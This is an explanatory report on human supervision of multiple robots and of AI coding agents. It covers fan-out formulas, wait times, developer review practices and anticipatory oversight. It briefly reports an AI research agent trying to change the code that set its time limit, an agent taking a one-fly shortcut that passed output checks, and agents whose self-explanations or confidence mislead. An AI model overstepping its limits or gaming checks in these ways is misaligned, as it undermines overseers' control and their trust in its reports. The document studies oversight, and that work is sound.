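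To reduce the curve to a single number, a designer chooses the lowest acceptable effectiveness. The neglect time is how long the robot takes to fall to that threshold. In an invented example, a robot averages 60% of full speed after 20 seconds without attention and 20% after 40 seconds. Its neglect time is 20 seconds if the threshold is 60% but 40 seconds if the threshold is 20%, so a neglect time means little unless the threshold is known. It is also only an average. If this robot either drives straight at the target or stands still, an average of 60% means that it has already stopped in four runs out of ten.

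The curve also falls faster when the terrain has more obstacles per square metre, but a larger area with the same obstacle density leaves it unchanged. Speed towards the target can overstate a robot's effectiveness, because the robot may be driving into a dead end and will later have to come back out.

Olsen and Goodrich compare communication latency to neglect. If a signal takes ten seconds to reach a robot and return, the robot has to manage for ten seconds without a useful reaction from its operator, even if the operator never looks away from the screen. They therefore think methods developed for delayed teleoperation, such as waypoints and automatic collision protection, also help one person run several robots. An operator can cut neglect short by looking back early, but cannot shorten a delay.

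### Attention demand, free time and fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich combine neglect time, NT, with interaction effort, IE, which is roughly the time a person needs to deal with a robot once they turn to it. They speak of "effort" because most of it is thinking, and an observer cannot tell whether a user is thinking about a robot or daydreaming. Their formulas are:

- Attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)
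- Free time = 1 − attention demand
- Fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

For example, suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of interaction and then runs for 40 seconds. It takes up 10 / 50 = 20% of the operator's time, so the fan-out is 50 / 10 = 5. While the first robot runs for 40 seconds, the operator can spend 10 seconds on each of four others and get back to the first just as it needs attention.

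Either doubling the neglect time to 80 seconds or halving the interaction effort to 5 seconds would raise the fan-out to 9. In practice, neglect time and interaction effort are linked. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes orders in formal logic. It might run for a long time on one order, but writing the order could take so long that the operator is worse off. If the neglect time in the example rose to 120 seconds and the interaction effort to 60, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3.

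Interaction effort also grows with the number of robots. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to deal with, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and expressing the plan as commands. An operator with a single robot can skip the choice and already knows the situation. With ten robots, the operator has to find the one that needs help and work out what has happened to it since they last looked. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that this catching up limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

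A computer can help the operator choose which robot to attend to, but not always well. Olsen and Goodrich compare the operator to a security guard with many cameras. If the system shows each camera in turn, a fast intruder may slip past. If it shows the cameras with the most movement, the guard will mostly see trees on a windy night. A system that points the operator to the robot making the least progress could likewise keep sending them back to one with a broken wheel that would be better abandoned.

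The task can also limit how many robots are useful. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot adds nothing, even if the operator has time for it.

### Why people return to a robot early

The obvious way to measure neglect time is to leave a robot alone and time how long it keeps making progress. Olsen and Wood did this with simulated robots in *Fan-out* (2004), giving each robot a random starting place and a random goal. These times were much longer than the times for which people actually left the robots alone, and Olsen and Wood identified three reasons from videotapes of the users.

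Users often saw that a robot was heading for a dead end and redirected it long before it got stuck. They also did not trust the robots to get round small obstacles, so they set nearby goals that they were sure a robot could reach. Finally, users were still paying attention to robots that were already moving. Someone who watches a robot drive for ten seconds to make sure it stops in the right place cannot help another robot, although those ten seconds would count as neglect time if measured with a stopwatch.

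Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, AT, which runs from one instruction until the robot either stops making progress or receives another instruction. With IT for interaction time, their formula is

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time relates to neglect time as follows, where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is also working:

AT = O × IT + NT

A car moves almost the whole time the driver is steering it, so O is close to 1, but its neglect time is close to zero. Activity time and interaction time are about equal, so the fan-out is about 1, meaning that a person can drive only one car at a time. A factory robot does nothing while an engineer sets it up, so O is zero, but it may then run for months after one day of setup. If O is 1, the 2004 formula gives the same result as the 2003 one. If O is zero, it gives one robot fewer, because a robot does no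 work while it receives instructions.

### Races with 18 robots

To measure fan-out, Olsen and Wood gave people more simulated robots than they could use and counted how many were moving on average. The robots had to search a maze for targets, and each part of the maze stayed hidden until a robot had visited it. Some of the first students they paid to take part didn't try very hard. Olsen and Wood then held races for groups of eight, with cash prizes, and the measured fan-out was much higher and more uniform.

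The robots differed only in how they dealt with obstacles. The simple robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot tried to get round an obstacle by bouncing off it, but got trapped in dead ends. The planning robot detected every obstacle within a certain radius and worked out the shortest way past them. Users controlled all three by dragging a marker to where the robot should go.

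In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races (64 trials in total) with 18 robots, ten targets and obstacles covering 35% of the maze. A second competition lowered the obstacle density to 22%. The table gives the averages.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
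| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

At the higher density, one person could keep three and a half times as many planning robots moving as simple ones. Almost all of the increase came from longer activity times, which rose from 4.36 for the simple robot to 14.42 for the planning robot, while interaction effort hardly changed.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, so they calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. If the formula is right, robots with the same controls should all give about the same interaction effort. The differences between robot types were not statistically significant in either competition, which supports the formula moderately. A comparison among eight people could easily miss a real difference, and in the second competition the highest value was about 26% above the lowest.

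A third competition had worse controls, with a smaller screen image that users had to scroll to see the whole maze. Interaction effort rose by about a quarter for the bouncing and planning robots and by 46% for the simple one, and the fan-out of the planning robot fell from 5.11 to 3.97. The measure can therefore detect a poor interface. But the simple robot, with a fan-out of only 1.12, no longer fitted the formula. Its users dealt with one robot almost continuously and spent their time entering commands, with very little planning.

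None of these robots could crash or fall into a hole. Olsen and Wood expect people to trust real robots less, which would shorten activity times.

### Faster robots

In a fourth competition, Olsen and Wood changed only the robots' speed. When the simple robot's speed rose from 3 to 6 to 9, its fan-out fell from 2.54 to 1.21 to 0.89. At the highest speed, the users could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

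The robot was no less capable at the higher speed, and its controls were the same. But it reached the next obstacle sooner, while the user still needed as long as before to see what had happened and decide what to do. If a robot covers a distance *d* on each instruction at a speed *v*, its activity time is *d*/*v*, and

fan-out = d / (v × IT)

Doubling the speed should therefore halve the fan-out, which is very close to what happened between speeds 3 and 6.

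Multiplying both sides by *v* gives the total distance the robots cover per unit of time, which is *d*/IT and doesn't depend on their speed. The user can give only so many instructions a minute, and each one moves a robot the same distance at any speed. The last column of the table, calculated from Olsen and Wood's figures, shows how well this holds.

| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Fan-out × speed |
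|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 8.0 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 3.11 | 18.7 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 12 | 1.82 | 21.8 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 24.3 |

Tripling the speed of the simple robots added almost nothing to the total distance they covered. A fivefold increase in the bouncing robots' speed raised their total by only about 80%. Part of that gain came from a fall in interaction effort, from 3.51 to 2.53. Olsen and Wood think effort fell because users with fewer moving robots spent less time monitoring them and switching between them.

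To benefit fully from a faster machine, its operator has to give instructions that each cover more work. The same should be true for an AI agent that acts faster than its supervisor can read. Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, but Olsen and Goodrich point out that this isn't worthwhile if the aim is to reach the target quickly. It could make sense if the robot's job is to study the trees and rocks along the way.

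### Measuring neglect tolerance with a second task

Olsen and Wood's activity times depend on both what a robot can do and what its user allows it to do. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, separated the two by forcing people to neglect a robot. After instructing a simulated robot, participants clicked a button, and the computer locked them out of controlling it for a random time. Meanwhile, they instructed a second robot or did two-digit sums. They could not go back to the first robot early, even if they did not trust it.

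The researchers measured performance as the robot's progress toward its goal along the shortest route, divided by the distance it could have covered at top speed. They plotted one curve for the decline in performance while the robot was alone and another for the period after the operator returned. Performance often kept falling just after the operator returned, while the operator worked out where the robot was and what it was doing. To keep performance above a threshold, the operator therefore has to return somewhat before it falls that far. For this reason, Crandall and colleagues define neglect tolerance by both the neglect time and the interaction time.

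Forty students with no experience of the robots took part in 120 sessions of ten minutes each. They used three kinds of control:

- With a joystick, the operator steered while the robot avoided obstacles.
- With turn-by-turn control, the operator told the robot what to do at the next junction.
- With waypoints, the operator marked a series of points, and the robot found its own way between them.

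The joystick brought a neglected robot back to good performance fastest. But after 30 seconds without attention, robots under joystick or turn-by-turn control had stopped or almost stopped making progress, while robots given waypoints were still at about 40% of capacity. An operator had to attend to a joystick robot almost constantly to keep it at an average of 30% of capacity.

Crandall and colleagues repeated the comparison of turn-by-turn control and waypoints with a real robot in a condemned building. Eight students took part, with Tetris as the second task. Waypoints had worked better in the simulation, but with the real robot, turn-by-turn control reached higher performance, though it still declined much faster. The robot's estimate of its own position was inexact, so a waypoint marked on the map did not always correspond to the right place in the building. Neglect times from a simulation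 can therefore mislead about a real machine, even about which form of control is better.

A designer can use measurements of single robots to check whether a mixed team is feasible. Each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. Suppose three robots each need 10 seconds of interaction, and two can run alone for 60 seconds but the third for only 15. The operator needs 20 seconds to attend to the first two, so the third falls below its threshold in every round, even though the team's average neglect time is 45 seconds.

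The researchers also used measurements from 13 people running up to two robots to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a task with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with turn-by-turn control, people finished much sooner than predicted. They were overloaded, so they parked the robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a target to appear near one of them. The formula treats robots as independent and does not account for this strategy. The predictions still ranked the different teams in almost the right order, which is what a designer choosing between them needs most.

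### Waiting for attention

The 2003 formula assumes that the operator is always busy and reaches each robot exactly when it needs help, which real operators cannot sustain. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance worsened significantly once people were busy for more than 70% of the time. In the earlier example, where each robot takes 20% of the operator's time, a 70% limit would reduce the fan-out from 5 to 3.5.

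A machine also has to wait if its operator is not ready for it. This may be harmless for a robot standing next to a tree, but an aircraft keeps flying and may enter a dangerous area or miss its target. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait: an aircraft waits for interaction while the operator works on its problem, in the queue while the operator is busy with another aircraft, and because of lost situation awareness if the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

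Waits for interaction are already part of interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two kinds together as WT and correct the formula to

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Suppose an aircraft can fly alone for 300 seconds and needs 60 seconds of interaction. With no waiting, the fan-out is 300 / 60 + 1 = 6. If the aircraft also waits an average of 40 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls to 300 / 100 + 1 = 4.

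This method is cautious because it may count some time twice. While one aircraft waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, and the formula already includes that work as interaction time. Waits caused by lost awareness are not counted twice, because the operator is not helping any aircraft during them. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as a more conservative upper limit, not an exact prediction.

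They tested the idea with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a bombing mission in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

- The manual display listed the schedule as a table of text.
- The passive display showed the same schedule as coloured timelines.
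- The active display also warned of busy periods ahead and recommended changes.
- The superactive display showed the timelines, but the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

The superactive display is an example of management by exception, or level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Waits averaged 81.5 seconds for interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds from lost awareness. Lost awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Typically, an operator forgot to order an aircraft to fire and left it circling, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

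Using data from the busier session, Cummings and Mitchell calculated that waits reduced the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The reduction was still 36% under management by exception, where the computer handled routine arming and firing. The operator still had to notice when a route needed to change, and often noticed late.

The active display seems to have caused the overload it was meant to prevent. Its users became absorbed in clearing up the busy periods the computer predicted and lost track of what the aircraft were doing at the time. Some of the recommended changes also removed one conflict but created another.

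*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account of the same experiment. Management by exception had the best results on several measures, but its aircraft destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. A 30-second chance to object protects a friendly target only if the operator is watching when the warning appears and knows that the target is friendly.

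The exact percentages are uncertain. With only three people for each display, one unusual participant could change the result considerably, and Cummings and Mitchell advise against generalising from it. Everyone supervised four aircraft, so the capacities were calculated from the formula rather than observed. The researchers also recorded lost awareness whenever an aircraft had a problem and its operator was doing nothing, so an operator silently thinking about the problem would have counted as unaware of it. The ranking of the waits is more certain, because waits from lost awareness were more than twice as long as the other two kinds combined.

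### Testing the predictions

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) compared predicted fan-out with the number of robots people could manage. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up," destroying any robots still inside. To pick up an object, the user had to find a city on a map of the United States, a task that stood in for identifying something in a video image.

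The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. However, users with six or eight robots lost significantly more robots than users with two or four. Crandall and Cummings put the best team size at four to six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

They then tried four ways of predicting this figure from measurements at a single team size, and none was consistently right. Counting the moving robots, as Olsen and Wood had done, and using the 2003 formula both gave a higher fan-out for larger teams, and came close to the observed range only with measurements from those teams. The formula with wait times gave similar answers for every team size, but they were too low, perhaps partly because it can count queueing time twice. The fourth method, which also took the robots' performance into account, gave a fan-out of three from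 most team sizes and five from teams of six.

Counting moving robots only works if the operator has as many robots as they could want, because the count in a team of two can never exceed two. The 2003 formula failed because neglect time was not a fixed property of the robots. People with two robots had time to spare, so they micromanaged, changing a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly. People with eight robots left each one alone until it reached its goal. They also sent the robots deeper into the maze, which made each trip longer. Interaction time, by contrast, was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Someone who tests a single robot and watches it closely will therefore tend to underestimate how long people will leave it alone when they are busy. This doesn't mean they should leave it alone for that long, and Crandall and Cummings estimate that people with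 larger teams less often chose the robot that most needed attention.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long the robot can work alone and how long the person estimates that it can. The robot's ability sets the highest possible fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below it as the gap between ability and estimate grows. For example, suppose a robot needs 10 seconds of interaction and can then run for 60 seconds, but its operator always returns after 20. By the 2003 formula, the robot's ability would allow a fan-out of 7, but the operator's habit reduces it to 3. This operator would benefit from a more accurate estimate of what the robot can do, but not from a robot that could run longer.

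As Perkins and colleagues expected, the two most common older models overestimated fan-out in their experiment. The new model was more accurate. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) reports the same advantage for the new model in a different test setting.

### Groups and fleets

All these formulas assume that the operator deals with one robot at a time. An operator who can send one command to a whole group can manage far more robots. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) extends the model to groups and finds that very large teams need such groups. But an operator who commands robots as a group can see less of what each one is doing and has less control over it.

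*GURU* (2026) cites field trials run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds. The person's workload repeatedly exceeded the researchers' threshold for overload. The trials show that one person can direct 100 robots, but not that a person can do so comfortably for long.

According to *advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, so each vehicle took up at most 2.3% of one person's time on average. This ratio is not a fan-out in Olsen and Wood's sense, because the fleet includes parked and charging vehicles, and the staff give advice rather than drive. It also depends on how well a vehicle can operate without help while it waits for an answer.

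## How software developers supervise coding agents

In the experiments with many robots, people instructed one robot while another worked alone. Software developers now do the same with coding agents. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Their focus had shifted from creating code to verifying it. Vella and Blincoe call the work of directing, evaluating and correcting an AI's output "supervisory engineering work."

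Park and colleagues examined how well Sheridan's five functions (planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning) describe this work. Their 19 participants had at least three years' experience and used coding agents regularly. Each brought a 40-minute task, approximately, from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or building a website that analyses chess mistakes. They worked with their usual agents, shared their screens and thought aloud. Afterwards they spent about half an hour drawing a diagram of how they supervise an agent, dividing the work into stages and marking the steps they repeat.

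The researchers built a first framework from eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11. They removed one stage and added one loop, and the later sessions produced no new stages.

The researchers showed participants Sheridan's framework before they drew their diagrams, but stressed that nobody had to follow it. Seeing it may have influenced how participants divided up their work. The stages that match Sheridan's are therefore weaker evidence than the ones that differ, which participants added despite having just seen his version. A 40-minute session also gives little chance to observe long waits, or lessons that become useful weeks later.

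### Seven stages

| Stage | What the developer does | What changed from Sheridan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Writes down the goal, limits and success criteria | Now includes the first round of teaching |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as it works | Now covers only work in progress |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | New |
| Review | Inspects and tests the finished work | Used to be part of monitoring |
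| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Now covers only corrections |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction by hand | Used to be part of intervening |
| Update assets | Records lessons in files that guide the agent in later tasks | Replaces learning |

Planning now includes the first round of teaching because a coding agent accepts instructions in ordinary language. SUPERMAN's operator had to demonstrate positions and enter forces, but a developer can give the agent the written plan. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching." Developers often revised the plan several times before letting the agent start, sometimes asking it to criticise the plan or fill in details.

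Waiting became a separate stage because agents can work for long periods without help. One participant used the time to plan and start other tasks, while another sometimes watched YouTube. Some alternated between reading the agent's output and leaving it alone during a single run. In the terms of the robot experiments, these developers were choosing how long to neglect the agent, which may be longer or shorter than its neglect time.

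Reviewing and monitoring are almost the same for someone watching a robot arm fetch a wrench, because the picture shows at the end whether the arm has it. Software takes more checking. One participant first looked at how many tests passed, then tried the new feature by hand. Another explained that a plan never captures everything the developer wants, so the agent guesses the rest, and the wrong guesses only show up at review.

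Developers now intervene at more than one stage. During a run, they sometimes send the agent another message without stopping it. If something is fundamentally wrong, they stop it and return to planning. If they find a problem at review, they either tell the agent what to correct or fix it themselves, usually because fixing the problem is quicker than explaining it.

Every correction leads to another review, and some of the 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) felt they had to reread all the code each time because the agent might have changed other parts too. Reviews therefore add up much like the waits in Sheridan and Ferrell's formula. In an invented example, a job with three rounds of correction needs four ten-minute reviews, or 40 minutes in total. A better plan that avoided two of those rounds would save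 20 minutes.

Sheridan's learning function mainly improves the supervisor's understanding. Developers also write lessons down for the agent so they don't have to repeat them in every task. Participants sometimes skipped this optional stage.

### What developers discuss on Reddit

Park and colleagues then used the seven stages to analyse discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three forums over three months in the summer of 2026. Two of the forums are about Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the third is for experienced developers. After removing irrelevant posts, they had a language model mark passages that fitted any of the seven stages. They kept the 102 threads with the most marked passages, which contained 12,912 comments.

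The researchers read 30 of these threads, chosen at random, and corrected the model's marking. They counted 1,114 passages: 366 on review, 230 on updating assets, 204 on planning, 127 on teaching, 74 on waiting, 73 on monitoring and 40 on manual fixes.

Review came up five times as often as monitoring, but developers do not necessarily spend five times as long on it. Someone can watch an agent for an hour and have nothing to write about, while a good way of reviewing code is worth recommending to others. The counts also do not measure which stages improve the software. The researchers selected threads that fitted the seven stages well, so the sample is a poor test of whether the framework is missing a stage. Some passages may not describe human work, since the researchers also counted supervision that developers had handed to other agents.

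Dhanorkar and colleagues found a similar pattern in their interviews. Participants talked most about reviewing finished work and rarely monitored agents in real time. However, 12 of the 17 worked at the same company, and they mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who give agents longer tasks might have more reason to check on the work while it is in progress.

Many developers on Reddit put extra effort into planning to save work later. They told the agent what not to build, listed the files it could change and defined "done" in one line. One reported that agents with a good plan could run for days without interruption. Park and colleagues did not measure whether more planning reduces later correction, and they suggest that future studies test this.

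Developers also used other agents as reviewers. Some chose a model from a different company, hoping it would have different blind spots. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice.

Some checks ran automatically through hooks, pieces of code that run at set points in an agent's work. One developer pointed out that an agent may give less weight to a written instruction as the conversation grows, whereas a hook runs every time. Another used a hook to run the most relevant test after each edit, so that the agent would catch a mistake before building on it. A remote arm with its own force sensors can similarly correct some errors before its supervisor looks.

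### Oversight in a biology laboratory

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. A team there was testing whether coding agents could do ordinary laboratory tasks in a way that scientists would accept. Passi and Singh use the team's experience to examine three practices: auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it in real time and steering it in advance.

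In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly, then average across the flies. Its results were within the permitted error, so it would have passed a check of the output. But the team also examined its method and found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. If three flies moved at 5, 10 and 15 millimetres a second, for example, an agent that measured only the second fly would get the correct average of 10 by luck.

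Auditing can reveal such a shortcut, but only after the agent has acted, and the records can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to name the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is not a reliable alternative, because the explanation may not match what it did.

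A person monitoring an agent in real time has to notice a problem while there is still time to act. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few important signals instead of everything the agent does. Ryo, the lead researcher on the project, demonstrated such a signal for a task in which the agent had to identify when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a plot of their positions doesn't show two lines rising and falling in turn, something has already gone wrong.

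However, the plot can look right when the analysis is wrong. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. If an agent passes data between them without adjusting for this, every label can be one video frame away from the movement it describes. The plotted lines still alternate, and the program reports no error.

The team ran the agents under set conditions and examined the results and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously, so this case is better evidence about what to monitor than about how well people monitor.

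Steering covers the instructions and limits a person sets before the agent starts. The team disagreed about how much of the method to include in the prompt. A minimal prompt contained little more than the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made helper functions. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used more tokens (the units of text that determine the cost of a run) with the maximal one.

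The project's supervisor worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test. That matters less to an ordinary user, who only wants a good result. But the user still has to write the prompt, and at some point describing every step takes as much effort as doing the job.

### Agents that choose their own methods

One objection to applying Sheridan's theory to AI agents is that they choose more of their own methods than older machines such as SUPERMAN, which could not have rewritten its own force limits. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. They cite the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to change the code that set the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

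However, supervisory control has arguably always allowed for some discretion. The term is based on an analogy with human staff, who choose many of their own methods, and Perseverance finds its own way around the areas its planners have ruled out. A developer can similarly set limits that the agent cannot change, for example by having the operating system enforce the time limit and giving the agent no permission to alter it.

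The comparison with human staff, though, is weaker than it looks. Baum and colleagues point out that employees learn what an organisation expects through training, experience and conversation. A manager can ask whether they understand why something matters and correct a misunderstanding. A supervisor cannot count on this working with an AI agent, and so has to write down much that an employee would already know. Fixed limits cover actions that the supervisor can foresee and a program can block. They would not have stopped the agent that measured one fly, because it used only the data it was meant to use.

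### Results without a clear ground truth

Software often lacks the clear ground truth of the physical systems behind Sheridan's theory, so developers rely on substitutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some treated passing tests as proof that code was correct, or assumed that an agent had followed its plan because the plan looked good. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and concluding that the code looked legitimate.

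This difference is one of degree. Physical work can also be hard to judge, as when Perseverance drives onto sand that looks firm. And software has an advantage, because a developer can rerun it on cases where the right answer is known. In the fruit fly task, the scientists could have added made-up data in which every fly's speed was far from the group's average, so that an agent that measured only one fly would have failed.

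One of Dhanorkar's participants went further and argued that nobody would need to read an agent's code if people took full responsibility for the tests. This would work only if the tests captured everything that mattered. The biology team were experts and had written their own criteria, but the wrong method still passed. Relying on tests written by the agent is even riskier, because a misunderstanding of the task could affect both the code and the tests.

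The separate review stage that Park and colleagues found seems a sensible adaptation to this problem. It lets the developer compare the result with what they wanted, including things they forgot to put in the plan.

### Oversight without constant monitoring

Checking everything a machine does defeats the purpose of delegation and may also be impossible. Writing about factories and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that a person monitoring a computer that makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than they can "has been given an impossible task," because they can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable overall.

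Supervisory control does not require constant monitoring. A rover team checks the results of a whole drive, and an operator with several robots checks each one from time to time. The supervisor does need a good way to decide when to look and what to look for.

Baum and colleagues propose what they call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the supervisor writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the following:

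- the purposes of the work and which of them come first
- what the agent may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should consider when no rule settles the matter
- the conditions under which it must hand a decision back

Afterwards, the supervisor examines what the agent did and revises the agenda, as in Sheridan's outer loop.

The agenda is meant to catch problems that do not show up in any single action. Suppose a research leader has an agent that declines meetings when the calendar is full. Each refusal is reasonable, but students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week the agent has turned away mostly students. The leader values mentoring highly and would never have chosen this pattern. A person approving refusals one at a time could easily miss it, but would be more likely to see it when reviewing the whole week.

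Baum and colleagues borrow a test from philosophy for whether an agent really follows such a commitment. The agent would have to act differently if the commitment were different. If the leader moved mentoring to the bottom of the agenda and the agent still declined the same meetings, it had not been following that part of the agenda.

They also argue that the leader must answer for harm within the scope of the role, even if the leader could not have foreseen it, because the leader had the chance to take precautions. Answering means giving an explanation, and the leader deserves blame only if there is no good justification or excuse. If the agent failed to follow a sound agenda, the company that provided it must answer too.

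The main danger is that a supervisor keeps a detailed agenda and a regular schedule of reviews without influencing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot rule out this illusion of control, but they think it makes the illusion easier to recognise. They would postpone using an agent in high-risk work if people cannot inspect it properly or change how it behaves.

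Rules for when an agent must hand a decision back to its supervisor also vary in reliability. Software can enforce "ask before deleting a file," but "ask when unsure" depends on the agent recognising its own uncertainty. One developer in Dhanorkar's study estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time while sounding very confident. Anticipatory oversight therefore works best where the supervisor can describe the dangerous actions in advance, or where harm builds up slowly enough for a later review to catch it.

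### Loss of skill and attention

Even a supervisor who knows when to look may have lost the skill to judge what they see. Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice people need to step in. An operator who has only monitored a plant for a long time may handle it like a beginner, overcorrecting and having to wait for feedback after each action. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

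Operators also lose track of what is happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer does not have that time. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they mean.

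Bainbridge also worried that later operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had learned by running them manually. Because people so rarely have to intervene in the most successful systems, those systems might need the greatest investment in training.

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If a company trains its models on such approvals, the models may learn to write more summaries of this kind, which would make careful checking even less likely. They present no measurements of this loop.

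Some experiments suggest that people learn less when an AI does the work. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises two studies. In the first, by Shen and Tamkin, people who had AI help with unfamiliar coding tasks scored 17% lower on a later skills test, and those who delegated everything learned least. In the second, by Sankaranarayanan, people who had used AI without restrictions had a 77% failure rate when they later maintained software without it, compared with 39% for people who had used AI with more structured support. These studies show what people failed to learn or understand, but not that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

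Evidence about existing skills is weaker. In a survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named loss of skill as a problem, but the survey did not measure their ability. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that the question is hard to settle because controlled experiments can measure learning but are small, while data on everyday AI use cover many people but do not record what they learn. The paper does not treat the current evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning at scale.

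People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as part of a plan that is still unfolding. This is a good reason to expect supervising agents to be harder to learn than using a search engine, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it.

Bainbridge's argument was originally about older machines, so the weakness it identifies in supervisory control is not specific to AI agents. Developers inherit that weakness, along with some possible remedies. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly recommend regular work without AI, as well as breaks and rotation between tasks. Some developers already do some work by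 hand. One on Reddit occasionally rewrites a risky function manually "to keep the map in my head."

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Bainbridge had warned that operators would stop trusting a computer that was made to fail more often to keep them alert. Telling supervisors beforehand that some errors will be planted, and pointing out each one after the check, might reduce this problem, because they would then know which mistakes were the agent's own.

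## Permission prompts in Claude Code and the size of an approval step

A developer who approves every action of a coding agent is using move-and-wait with very short moves. The signal takes almost no time to travel, so the delay is the developer's response time.

Sheridan and Ferrell's formula adds one delay for every wait, so the number of prompts can greatly affect how long a job takes. If a job has 120 actions and the developer approves each one after an average of 50 seconds, the agent waits 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. If the developer instead approves six steps of 20 actions each, and takes 130 seconds over each step because there is more to read, the agent waits 780 seconds, or 13 minutes.

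The response times in this example are invented, but developers do take about that long between requests. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex. The median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes. SyFI's *TraceLab* website gives medians of 120 seconds for Claude Code and 59 seconds for Codex. A permission prompt usually needs less thought than a new request, so these figures are only a rough guide.

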